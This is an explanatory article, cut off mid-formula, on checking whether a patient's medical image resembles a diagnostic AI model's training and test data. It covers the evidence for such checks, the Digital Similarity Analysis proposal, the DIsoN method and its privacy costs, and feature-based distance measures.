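# Checking whether a patient's image resembles a diagnostic model's training and test data before the model is used

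## What the check does and the ideas it rests on

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that are unlike the data used to develop a machine-learning model. In medical imaging, it can screen images before a diagnostic model (the AI system that analyses a patient's X-ray or scan) processes them. Separate software compares the patient's image with the images the developer used to train and test the model, and flags it if it differs too much from them. Most work on such checks is still experimental.

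The check is meant for cases like one from the university hospital in Freiburg. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, ran a commercial chest X-ray tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, on images of children aged 2 to 14. Its developer had trained it on 262,445 X-rays of adults, and its European clearance covers patients aged 14 and over. One image was of a ten-year-old with a history of Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in the first right rib. The tool marked the right area and gave it an abnormality score of 73 out of 100, well above the 15 needed to count as positive. But it labelled the area consolidation, fibrosis and nodule, the nearest matches among the ten findings it can report, which do not include bone tumours. A physician who knew the child's history would probably catch the mistake. The tool's output, a map with a score for each finding, had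 no place for a warning that the image was unlike those it was trained on.

The check would run after a technician acquires the patient's image and before the model processes it. It would compare the image with reference images, which are the developer's training images, test images or both. If the image resembles them closely enough, the model would process it and the physician would read the result as usual. If not, the check would alert the physician before they rely on any answer from the model. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026), a policy paper from the Paragon Health Institute, proposes a voluntary service of this kind called Digital Similarity Analysis.

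### Training, testing and what a measured accuracy covers

Software represents an image as a grid of numbers, so a greyscale picture 500 pixels wide and 500 high is 250,000 numbers. A neural network, the usual kind of diagnostic model, uses a very large set of adjustable values, called parameters, to turn these numbers into an answer. As Coleman describes training, the network produces an output for an image whose correct answer is on record, and an algorithm measures the gap between the output and that answer. The algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the gap, and adjusts each one slightly to shrink it. This procedure repeats for every training image, often several times. Any rule the network uses to recognise an enlarged heart therefore comes from the training images rather than from a programmer.

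A network can fit its training images so closely that it does badly on any others, so developers hold some labelled images back. For *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022), Wollek, Willem and colleagues built a version of CheXnet, a widely used research model for chest X-rays, from a public collection of 112,120 images. They used 78,468 images to set the parameters, 11,219 to choose the best version of the model, and 22,433, the test data, to measure the finished one. No patient was in more than one group. The test score is a fair estimate of accuracy on new patients as long as their images resemble the collection. Because the test data came from the same collection as the training data, the score can show whether a model has merely memorised its training images, but not how well it will do at a hospital whose images differ from the whole collection.

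Performance can fall steeply. A chest X-ray system described in *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (2022) had an F1 score of 0.831 in its training setting and 0.653 in the hospital that adopted it. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of abnormal images a system catches with the share of its alarms that are right.) Many of the missed cases involved fractured ribs or collarbones, which were labelled in only 0.46% of the training images. But the two settings differed in several ways. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set and 27.9% of the hospital's test set, and F1 tends to fall when abnormal images become rarer, even if the model treats each image exactly as before. Unfamiliar images can therefore account for only part of the drop, and nobody has worked out how much.

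Children are a cleaner test because the anatomical reason for the error is known. A child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained models to recognise enlarged hearts on four collections of mostly adult X-rays and then ran them on healthy children. The younger the child, the more often the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart (a correlation of −0.93 between age and the false-alarm rate, for children under 11). Matching the contrast of the children's images to that of the adults' did not eliminate these errors. The models showed no consistent error with age in healthy adults, so testing only on adults would not have revealed the problem.

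A model can still be right about an image that falls outside the reference images, so a flag is a reason for doubt, not a prediction that the model is wrong. How much doubt depends on the patient and the task. With its adult settings, the Freiburg tool caught 87.5% of the children who had a relevant finding and correctly cleared 82.3% of those who had none (74% at ages 2 to 6 and about 90% in the older children). An earlier evaluation on 2,273 children, *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (2022), found an overall accuracy of 87.5%, which rose to 96.9% when enlarged hearts and children aged two or younger were excluded. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found a loss of performance in all but two, with the worst results at age two and under. The share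 of lung nodules detected fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children.

### Kinds of difference

An image can differ from the reference images because it looks different or because it shows something the model wasn't trained to identify. A change in appearance is usually called covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines this as a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(x), while the relation between input and correct label, P(y|x), stays the same. Here x is the image and y is the label. Examples include another scanner, a different technique, the shadow of a pacemaker and a patient's unusual anatomy. Semantic shift occurs when an image shows a class that was absent from training, such as a bone tumour that the model has no label for. The ten-year-old's X-ray differed in both ways, and a check might well detect the small chest but miss the tumour.

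Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, list seven factors that can make an image out-of-distribution: the type of imaging, the body part, the view, the image quality, the acquisition protocol, the disease and the patient group. They class a wrong type of imaging or a wrong body part as contextual shift, a separate category, because any answer the model then gives is meaningless. They class a new patient group as covariate shift, and one of their examples is a child's chest X-ray sent to a model for adults. The enlarged-heart experiment doesn't fit that label perfectly, because a ratio of heart to chest that means disease in an adult can be normal in a small child. Age therefore changes both the image and the correct way to read it.

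Researchers disagree about whether changes of appearance should trigger a flag. Some hold that a good model should cope with them and that a detector should react only to new conditions. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) rejects this view for high-risk uses, because a change of appearance can remove the information a prediction needs while the model's confidence stays high, and because privacy and practical limits make it hard to collect training images with every artefact that occurs in hospitals. This argument seems right for an artefact that hides part of the lung, but less obviously right for a new scanner whose images the model handles well, where a flag takes up the physician's time without any benefit.

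Differences also come in degrees. Far-OOD images differ grossly from the reference images. Wollek and colleagues' title gives the example of a knee X-ray sent to a chest model, which can happen because hospital staff tag body parts by hand and sometimes get the tag wrong. CheXnet on its own rejected none of the non-chest images they gave it. Near-OOD images differ subtly, though usage of the term varies. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical OOD detection, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on one type of brain MRI. They classed scans of the heart and abdomen as far-OOD, and brains with strokes or tumours as near-OOD. They put brain scans from a scanner not used in training in a separate class, "covariate-shifted in-distribution", because the diagnoses had not changed. They also argue that detectors should be able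 to pick such scans out, particularly in medicine. For a check on individual patients, counting a change of scanner as near-OOD is simpler.

### From score to flag

A typical check reduces the image to a list of numbers, its feature vector, and computes an OOD score from that vector. The score is higher when the image is less like the reference images. The check flags the image if the score is above a chosen threshold. Hong and colleagues write this rule as s(x) > τ, where s(x) is the score and τ is the threshold.

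An invented example shows how researchers grade such a score. Suppose a check for an adult chest model scores twenty new adult X-rays at 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40, and five children's X-rays at 21, 35, 39, 50 and 60. With a threshold of 38, nineteen of the twenty adult images (95%) pass, and the one at 40 is a false alarm. The check flags the children's images at 39, 50 and 60 but misses those at 21 and 35.

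| Measure | What it asks | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | In how many of the 100 possible pairs of one child and one adult does the child's image score higher? | 86 of 100, or 86% |
| FPR95 | With the threshold set so that 95% of adult images pass, what share of the children's images also pass? | 2 of 5, or 40% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95%) describes a check at a single threshold, where a false positive is an unlike image that passes as familiar. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same check. For example, when the unlike images come from children, a check with an AUROC of 86% can still pass two in five of them without a flag.

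### How the check differs from other safeguards

Hospitals can also monitor their images in bulk. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), a group led from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used one method both to check single images and to monitor them in bulk. On single images, it flagged 85.4% of children's chest X-rays and passed 85.1% of adults', so it also flagged about one adult image in seven. The group then simulated a hospital that receives 100 chest X-rays a day, with three to five of them coming from children after the first month. A running total of small deviations detected the change within a day, although it had also raised some false alarms beforehand.

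Such an alarm means that the hospital's mix of images has changed, but a physician can't use it to judge whether a particular X-ray is unusual, and a single child among a hundred adults hardly shifts a daily average. Bulk monitoring can also track the model's accuracy, but that requires a steady supply of newly labelled images, as Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*. Comparing inputs needs no diagnoses, which is partly why it suits a check that has to run before a diagnosis is made.

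An image-quality check looks for faults such as blur, rotation or a chest that is partly outside the frame. Agarwal and colleagues removed 42 of their 1,000 X-rays for reasons like these. The remaining 958 were good enough to read, and all of them showed children. Poor quality is one way an image can differ from the reference images, but a sharp, well-positioned X-ray can still differ in other ways, such as the patient's age.

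The model's own confidence requires no extra computation, but it can't reliably replace the check. CheXnet, for instance, produces a raw value x for each finding and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a raw value of 3 becomes 0.95 and a value of 6 becomes 0.998. Training adjusts the raw values to separate chest X-rays with a finding from chest X-rays without it, but nothing in training keeps the values near zero for an image of a knee. Zamzmi and colleagues note that common types of network can become overconfident on inputs very different from their training data.

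Low confidence is no better as a guide, because it may only mean that two diseases look alike on an ordinary X-ray. Hong and colleagues therefore distinguish measuring a model's uncertainty from detecting OOD images, even though researchers often use uncertainty to detect them. They also distinguish OOD detection from anomaly detection, which in medicine mostly means finding disease by looking for differences from healthy images. A check that flagged every diseased lung would be useless for a model meant to diagnose lung disease.

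### The evidence behind devices already in use

All this matters more because buyers often can't see how a device has performed on patients like theirs. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public records of all 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list up to the end of August 2024, about three-quarters of them in radiology. They found a clinical performance study reported for 505 devices (55.9%). The records for 218 (24.1%) expressly stated that no such study had been done, and those for the other 180 did not specify. Of the 505 studies, 12 were randomised trials, 145 gave information by sex and 117 by age group. Manufacturers may hold unpublished evidence, but hospitals cannot assess it. The list had grown to 1,357 devices by December 5, 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3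 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined recalls of 950 devices after clearance. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 109 of those recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. After adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and specialty, the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

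A later analysis of the 903-device list, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also found that recalls were more common among devices without a clinical study (7.8%) than among devices with one (2.6%). The evidence for a link was weak after adjustment for other characteristics. Devices with missing study information had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. All of these findings are associations. The studies establish that many devices have limited evidence behind them, but it is unknown whether a similarity check would have prevented any of the recalls, because none of the studies recorded whether the images behind a recall were unlike the device's development data.

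### Why a demographic summary cannot settle it for one patient

Coleman argues that publishing the demographics of the training data is not enough for a physician to judge whether a patient's image resembles it, because a network works on edges, textures and pixel values. The training data may include many people of the patient's age, sex and race whose images all look much alike, and the patient's image may still be far from every one of them. A demographic summary also leaves out differences that come from the machine or its operator. Machines vary in contrast and resolution, and in an ultrasound of the heart, the operator's choice of plane affects the measured thickness of the heart wall.

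A summary can also be true but misleading. Children make up under 1% of the standard chest X-ray collection used for CheXnet and about 3% of another, PadChest, according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (2026). Both could be described as "includes children", but Erdman and colleagues found that the children in these collections are mostly older, with almost no infants, so a physician with a one-year-old patient could be falsely reassured. A physician who went by age alone might also set aside a model that would have worked, since some of the paediatric images in the FDA group's experiment looked very much like adult ones.

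Demographic facts are still useful. The tool was cleared for patients aged 14 and over, so a simple rule on the age field would have stopped the ten-year-old's X-ray without any comparison of images. Such a rule is cheap and easy to understand, and a hospital should probably have one whatever else it installs. But it works only if the record is correct and has a field for the difference that matters. An unrecorded implant, or a knee X-ray filed as a chest X-ray, has to be detected from the image itself.

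## Choosing the reference images and getting access to them

A check that uses the patient's image itself needs other images to compare it with. The developer has the training images, which show what the diagnostic model could have learned, and the test images, which show the kinds of image on which its accuracy was measured.

### Training images, test images or both

A new image can resemble both sets, one of them or neither. The examples below are for an imaginary chest X-ray model.

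| The patient's image resembles | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets | The model learned from such images, and its accuracy on them is on record | An adult from the hospital that supplied both sets |
| Training images only | The model learned from such images, but nobody has measured how well | A teenager, if the few teenagers in the collection all went into training |
| Test images only | The model never learned from such images, but its accuracy on them is on record | An adult from a second hospital that supplied only test images |
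| Neither set | There is no direct evidence | A two-year-old |

If a patient's image resembles some of the training images but none of the test images, that is only weak evidence that the model will work on it. For example, if the training set contains images from a few teenagers and 100,000 adults, the teenagers' images may hardly change the model's parameters, or the model may have memorised them without learning anything that applies to other teenagers.

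The third case is harder to handle. Checking against only the training images would flag the adult from the second hospital even if the model had done well there, while a check that used the test images would pass the same patient even if it had done badly. A useful check therefore also needs the model's results on the similar test images.

A test set may include very few people who resemble the patient. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 1% of the people in a test set of 300 resemble the patient, that is three people. A model that was right about all three could still be wrong about as many as 63% of such patients (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

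The value of the test images also depends on where they came from. When a developer splits one collection into training and test data, as happened with CheXnet, both parts come from the same hospitals and scanners and have the same mix of patients. An image that resembles one part will nearly always resemble the other, so the two middle rows of the table rarely apply and the second comparison mostly repeats the first. An external test set, from an institution that supplied no training images, can cover scanners and patients that the training data lacks.

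Models also tend to be less accurate on external data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng of Johns Hopkins University reviewed 86 radiology algorithms and found that over 80% did worse on external data, 24% of them substantially, according to *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. All six models in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) also did worse. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), several models that predicted malignancy from breast images had an average AUROC 0.12 lower on images collected by Emory University and the company iCAD than on the original data.

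External testing is still uncommon in some fields. Only 18.8% of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) did any. The review also recommends that researchers state whether they tested on a held-out part of the same dataset, a later edition of it, another public dataset, or in a clinical test at several institutions, because these provide different levels of evidence. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (2026) distinguishes external validation, which uses an independent institution or group of patients, from prospective validation, which uses patients seen after the model was finished. A prospective test at the original hospital provides valuable evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't add images from a new site to the reference set.

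Outsiders often can't tell which kind of test set a device has. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, found evidence of testing across several cohorts, institutions, devices or external datasets in 174 (33.5%) of 519 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025. They had excluded another 586 summaries that contained no evidence on any of the topics they were studying. If none of those 586 devices had such testing, the share across all the summaries falls to about 16%. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers may have done more than they reported. In Lin and colleagues' sample, 81.6% of summaries did not give the number of sites.

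### Digital Similarity Analysis

Coleman's proposal, Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA), would use both sets. It would combine four scores:

- the similarity of the patient's image to the training data as a whole;
- the percentage of training images that are highly similar to it;
- its similarity to the test data as a whole;
- its similarity to the closest single test image.

The test-data scores would matter more, because the manufacturer checked the device's performance on the test data. Coleman adds that the influence of any training image is hard for outsiders to judge, because only the manufacturer knows the learning rate, which limits how far one image can move the parameters, and the number of passes through the data.

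The first reason is good when the test set is external, but if the test set comes from the same collection as the training data, the extra weight mostly means counting the same similarity twice. The second reason is less convincing if the manufacturer runs the service, since the manufacturer could look up both settings.

Two of the component scores could also mislead. One is the percentage of training images that closely resemble the patient's, which would count against patients from a small but well-covered group. If 2,000 of 100,000 training images are close matches, the model may have had plenty to learn from, but the score is only 2%, while a patient of a more common type might get 40%. The fourth score would rise if the patient's image had one close match in the test data, even if the model had misread that match, because none of the four scores accounts for whether the model was right.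 Both problems look fixable, because the manufacturer has the number of matching images and the model's test results.

DSA would compare images by basic visual attributes rather than by the diagnostic model's own features, using existing pixel-similarity measures and other image-analysis algorithms. Image networks commonly find features by sliding small grids of numbers, called kernels, across the image to pick out edges and textures. Training sets these numbers, so they differ from device to device. Coleman decided against copying the kernels because manufacturers would have to reveal trade secrets and each device would need a custom-built check. Using more basic attributes makes a standard product possible, and Coleman wants one that rural and poorer hospitals could afford. But a check that uses different features from the model's may react to differences that the model ignores and miss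 others that change its answer.

Either the manufacturer or a DSA vendor would host the service, and the hospital would upload each patient's image over a secure connection. The reference images would stay confidential, and the physician would decide what to do about a flag. Coleman expects manufacturers to volunteer because the service could reassure buyers and avoid the cost of outside certification. But every flag is a reason not to use the device, so a manufacturer that hosts its own check has a motive to make it lenient.

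A health-policy think tank proposed DSA, which is still a hypothesis. The paper describes no prototype, gives no formula for combining the four scores, and leaves the thresholds to future testing.

### Documented exclusions and image metadata

Part of the boundary is often written down before anyone compares images. A device's instructions may rule out children or side views, and its developer may report removing patients with implants from the training data. For *DIsoN*, a study of a detection method described below, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained a chest X-ray model on frontal views of patients without support devices such as pacemakers. An X-ray showing a pacemaker counted as outside the training data only because they had excluded such images.

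The patients a tool is cleared for may differ from the patients in its data. The Freiburg tool, for example, is cleared for use on a 15-year-old, but its training data came from adults. A check based only on the tool's instructions would pass this patient, so a hospital needs to know both which patients are permitted and which patients were in the data.

Software can apply some exclusions without examining the picture. Hospitals store most medical images in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a format that attaches a header of text fields to each image.

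| Mismatch | Header field | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A CT scan sent to an X-ray model | Type of imaging | Few, as the machine normally fills this in |
| A child sent to an adult model | Age or date of birth | Mistakes in the record |
| A side view sent to a frontal-view model | View position | May be blank or wrong |
| A knee sent to a chest model | Body part | Staff sometimes enter the wrong part |
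| A scanner that the developer never used | Manufacturer and model | Works only if the developer has named its scanners |
| A pacemaker | Usually none | Needs the image |
| A disease absent from training | None, since nobody has diagnosed it yet | Needs the image, and may be missed even then |

The scanner rule will often be impossible to write. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a 2024 survey of the public documentation for 14 medical imaging products, found the kind of input accepted for all 14, the source of the training data for only five, and the imaging instruments for only two.

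It makes sense to apply the header rules first, because they make the image comparison easier to interpret. Once they have excluded images with the wrong body part, view or age, a flag from the comparison points to something the header did not show.

### Four ways to reach the reference images

The comparison requires the developer's images, or something derived from them, and developers rarely release either. Lin and colleagues found that 612 of 691 devices (88.6%) had no testing or validation data online. Some was online for 28.4% of devices cleared in 2021 or later, compared with 1.6% of earlier ones. Coleman says manufacturers have commercial reasons for secrecy, because the training data is valuable property and because critics or competitors might use a description of it to shame them over the data's lack of diversity. The patients in the images also have a right to privacy.

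A developer that won't release its images can still support a check in one of four ways.

| Arrangement | What leaves the developer | What leaves the hospital | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship statistical summaries | Averages and spreads of feature vectors | Nothing | Lost detail |
| Ship feature vectors | One vector for each reference image | Nothing | Developers may refuse |
| Upload the patient's image | Only the result | The image | The hospital must trust the host |
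| Exchange model parameters | Updated parameters | Updated parameters | A network to train for every patient |

A summary typically gives the average feature vector for each diagnosis and how widely the images scatter around it. The hospital's software measures how far the new image is from each average, often as a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the scatter. Summaries are small and reveal little about any one patient, but they can hide gaps in the training data. If half the training images have a value of 0 on some feature and half have 10, the average is 5, so a new image at 5 looks typical even though no training image is near it.

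Shipping the feature vectors avoids this problem, because the software can look for the nearest individual images. Wagner and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings because of privacy, ownership and size. Size seems the weakest of these reasons. ResNet18, a common small network, turns an image into 512 numbers, or about two kilobytes, so the vectors for 100,000 images would take up about 200 megabytes. Ownership and privacy are more serious obstacles, since the developer would be giving every customer a record derived from each patient in its collection.

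Uploading the patient's image, as DSA would, keeps the reference images with their owner and allows any method of comparison. The privacy risk then falls on the patient, whose image goes to an outside company. Coleman would require the host to comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. If the diagnostic model runs on the manufacturer's servers, the image has to go there anyway, so the check adds little risk. If a separate vendor hosts the check, the manufacturer has to trust that vendor with its reference images.

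Parameter exchange is meant to avoid moving images or feature vectors in either direction. The idea comes from federated learning, in which several sites train one model together by exchanging parameters instead of data.

### Decentralized Isolation Networks

Wagner and colleagues' method, Decentralized Isolation Networks (DIsoN), trains a new classifier for each patient to separate the patient's image from the training images. If the image has something the training images lack, such as a pacemaker, the classifier should find the difference quickly. Training takes longer when the image resembles the training images, because there are few differences to find, so DIsoN uses the training time to measure similarity.

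The procedure runs as follows.

1. The developer copies the part of the diagnostic model that turns images into feature vectors, adds a new final layer with random parameters, and sends a copy of this network to the hospital.
2. The developer trains its copy on training images, all with the label 0. The hospital trains its own copy on the patient's image, with the label 1.
3. The hospital sends its parameters back, and the developer averages the two copies, giving its own a weight of 0.8 and the hospital's 0.2. The averaged network starts the next round.
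4. Both sites test the averaged network. Training stops once the network has put the patient's image in the right class five times running and does the same for at least 85% of the training images.
5. The number of rounds is the result. A low number means that the image was easy to separate, so the check flags it.

Wagner and colleagues use the number of rounds as their score, so a high score means a familiar image. Negating this score would give an OOD score that rises as images become less familiar.

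It may seem odd that this works, since each site sees only one label and could learn to give the same answer every time. The averaging prevents it. Write θ for the shared parameters at the start of a round, η for the learning rate, and g for a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would increase a site's error fastest. If each site takes a single step, the developer's copy becomes θ − ηg₁ and the hospital's becomes θ − ηg₂. Their weighted average is

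θ − η(0.8g₁ + 0.2g₂).

One computer holding all the images would reach the same parameters by training on a batch of 16 training images and four copies of the patient's image, because training images would make up 0.8 of the batch. In practice, each site takes many steps per round to reduce communication, so the match is only approximate.

With so much training on one image, the network may memorise it, which would make every patient's image look easy to separate from the reference images. Wagner and colleagues counter this by randomly altering the images during training, such as by rotating or cropping them. This raised AUROC by 13.7 percentage points on skin images.

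They also restricted the comparison to training images with the diagnosis the model predicts for the patient. This makes familiar images harder to separate. The restriction raised average AUROC only from 78.3% to 79.5%, but cut average FPR95 from 67.4% to 56.2%. This version has to run the diagnostic model first, so a hospital that wanted a check before use would have to hide the model's answer until the check finished.

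### How well it worked

For chest X-rays, Wagner and colleagues used 23,345 frontal images without support devices. They kept 1,000 for testing and added 1,000 images with pacemakers. They also tried to detect rulers in skin images and text in breast ultrasound scans. Of the methods compared with DIsoN, CIDER performed best on average. It changes the diagnostic model's training so that images with the same diagnosis have similar feature vectors. The table gives DIsoN's results with the same-diagnosis restriction.

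| Unlike images | DIsoN: AUROC | DIsoN: FPR95 | CIDER: AUROC | CIDER: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with pacemakers | 83.9% | 60.5% | 77.7% | 68.5% |
| Skin images with rulers | 88.0% | 40.1% | 83.4% | 60.6% |
| Breast ultrasound with text | 66.6% | 67.9% | 61.0% | 85.7% |
| Average | 79.5% | 56.2% | 74.0% | 71.6% |

The published FPR95 figures appear to give the share of familiar images that the check flags by mistake when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of unlike images, which reverses the definition given earlier. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of familiar images (57 of 142 in the skin test and 38 of 56 in the ultrasound test) but not to whole numbers of unlike images. If this interpretation is right, a hospital that wanted to catch 95% of pacemakers would also have to accept flags on about 60% of ordinary chest X-rays. That is far too many for routine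 use, even though DIsoN did better than the methods it was compared with.

The size of DIsoN's lead on ultrasound is uncertain. ViM, a method that needs no change to the diagnostic model, had an FPR95 of 69.6%, or 39 of the 56 familiar images, only one more than DIsoN's 38. The chest X-ray test used far more images. On that test, a method based on statistical summaries reached an AUROC of only 55.5%, little better than chance, which fits the argument that summaries lose detail.

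In tests on microscope images of tumours, DIsoN was best at detecting images from other cancers, species, stains or scanners, with an average AUROC of 69.0%, compared with 64.5% for PALM, a relative of CIDER. PALM did slightly better than DIsoN on images from entirely different medical applications, at 99.4% compared with 98.3%. Simpler methods may therefore be enough to detect gross mismatches, while subtle ones remain hard to detect with all the methods.

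Wagner and colleagues conclude that comparing a new image directly with the training images improves detection. Their results only partly support this, because they did not test a nearest-neighbour search on feature vectors, which is a much simpler way to compare images directly. If that search were just as accurate, accuracy would not be a reason to train a network for every patient.

### The cost and privacy of exchanging parameters

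DIsoN takes roughly 40 seconds to 4 minutes per image. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need between one and seven hours of computing. Images that resemble the training data take the most rounds, so the images of ordinary patients, who are the majority, are the slowest to check. The delay may be acceptable for a routine scan but not in an emergency.

The two sites must also send the network back and forth in every round. ResNet18, the network used in these experiments, has about 11 million parameters, or roughly 45 megabytes. Checking a chest X-ray for the maximum of 100 rounds would transfer about nine gigabytes, hundreds of times the size of the X-ray. The hospital's computer must also be able to train a network. *Secure On-Device Video OOD Detection Without Backpropagation* (2025) proposes sharing the work between the cloud and a device that can't do any training, but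 for video rather than for this kind of comparison.

Exchanging parameters doesn't guarantee privacy either. The developer has both the parameters it sent and the ones that come back. If the hospital took a single step, the developer could subtract one set from the other and divide by the learning rate to get the exact gradient for the patient's image. In a gradient inversion attack, someone reconstructs an image from a gradient like this. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) treats such attacks as a real threat to medical images.

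Attacks that recover training images from a network's updates are getting stronger. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 everyday photographs by only observing the updates from an honestly trained network. Mixing many images in a batch used to give some protection. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that one type of attack works less well when a batch contains more images with the same label. In DIsoN, the hospital trains on one patient's image with a label the developer already knows, so there are no other patients' images to hide it.

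DIsoN does give the image some protection, because the hospital normally takes many training steps per round and alters the image at random, so the developer sees only the combined effect. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* also examines training over many steps, including the case where the attacker knows the learning rate, batch size and number of passes and can simulate the training. A developer that supplied the DIsoN software would probably know all three. When Wagner and colleagues claim that DIsoN respects privacy, they mean that the hospital and developer exchange no images or feature vectors. They did not try to reconstruct any images, so they have not shown that nobody could recover them.

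The hospital could add noise to its parameters before sending them. The shadow defence does this mainly in the sensitive areas of an image, and its F1 score was less than 1% below that of the best existing methods. But the defence is meant for ordinary federated training. DIsoN's result is the number of rounds, and nobody has measured how noise would change that number.

Uploading the image looks like the better choice for a hospital that already trusts the developer with patients' images under a contract. It's faster, it needs no training at the hospital, and the developer can compare the image with its test data as well as its training data. Parameter exchange makes more sense where law or policy forbids the image from leaving the hospital, provided someone first tests how much of the image the parameters reveal.

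## Measuring how far a new image lies from the reference images

To compare a patient's image with the reference images, a check has to turn each image into a feature vector and then score how far the patient's vector lies from the reference vectors. No score can reflect a difference between images that the features don't capture.

### Pixels and histograms

The simplest feature vector is the list of pixel values. It works badly because anatomy never lines up exactly between patients. Suppose a rib shows up as two bright pixels in a row of six: 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, 0. In another patient it sits one pixel further right: 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 0. Subtracting one row from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up gives 162. A row with no rib, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, also differs from the first by 162, so a slightly shifted rib counts as much as a missing one.

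A histogram avoids the problem by counting how many pixels have each brightness, wherever they are. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) uses these counts as the feature vector of a 3D scan and scores them with classical methods such as Mahalanobis distance, explained below. The method came second in its track of the 2022 Medical Out-of-Distribution Challenge. A wider test in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) found that the best of the established methods had a mean false-positive rate of 31%. The histogram method matched and often beat the established methods, though it lost in several individual tests.

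A histogram doesn't record where pixels are, so scrambling an image's pixels leaves its histogram unchanged. Histogram checks can also miss abnormalities when artefacts vary across the reference images. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes a check that looks for any brightness level whose count is more than four standard deviations above the reference average. This check can detect only patches of uniform brightness. Image preparation had left a spike in every brain scan's histogram, but the spike varied so much across the reference scans that it never crossed the limit. A new patch of the same brightness could therefore go unnoticed.

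Histograms probably suit CT best, because CT brightness follows a physical scale. The brightness of an ordinary X-ray depends on exposure and processing, so a histogram check might flag many images that the diagnostic model handles well.

### Tools for matching two pictures

Coleman lists several image-comparison tools that Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA) could use. One is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images at matching positions. Engineers developed it to measure how far a compressed picture has degraded from its original, but two patients' X-rays have no common original. For the two rows with the displaced rib, SSIM is about 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical.

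Three other tools, SIFT, SURF and ORB, pick out distinctive points in one image and look for the same points in another. SURF and ORB are built for speed. Matching points works well for finding one building in two photographs, but two patients' chests are different objects, and their points may fail to match only because they are different people. The tools are also designed to ignore some changes that matter here. SIFT, for example, finds features regardless of size and rotation, so it could match parts of a child's small chest, or of an upside-down X-ray, with an ordinary adult image.

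Coleman notes that such algorithms have worked for facial recognition, finding duplicates and retrieving similar images. Most of these tasks involve finding the same face or picture again, whereas a similarity check has to decide whether a new patient belongs with a group of other people. SSIM, SIFT, SURF and ORB therefore look like poor choices for the main comparison. Cosine similarity, which Coleman also lists, measures the angle between two feature vectors, so its usefulness depends on the features. A tool made for radiology, also on the list, and pretrained networks, which the paper mentions briefly, are better candidates.

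### Radiomic measurements

Radiomics describes an image using measurements with fixed definitions, such as its average brightness or how often a dark pixel sits next to a bright one. Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD), the radiology tool on Coleman's list, uses 464 of these measurements. In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) compute them by filtering each image to separate coarse detail from fine, then measuring brightness and texture in each version.

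FRD compares two sets of images. It is the logarithm of a distance d, where

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

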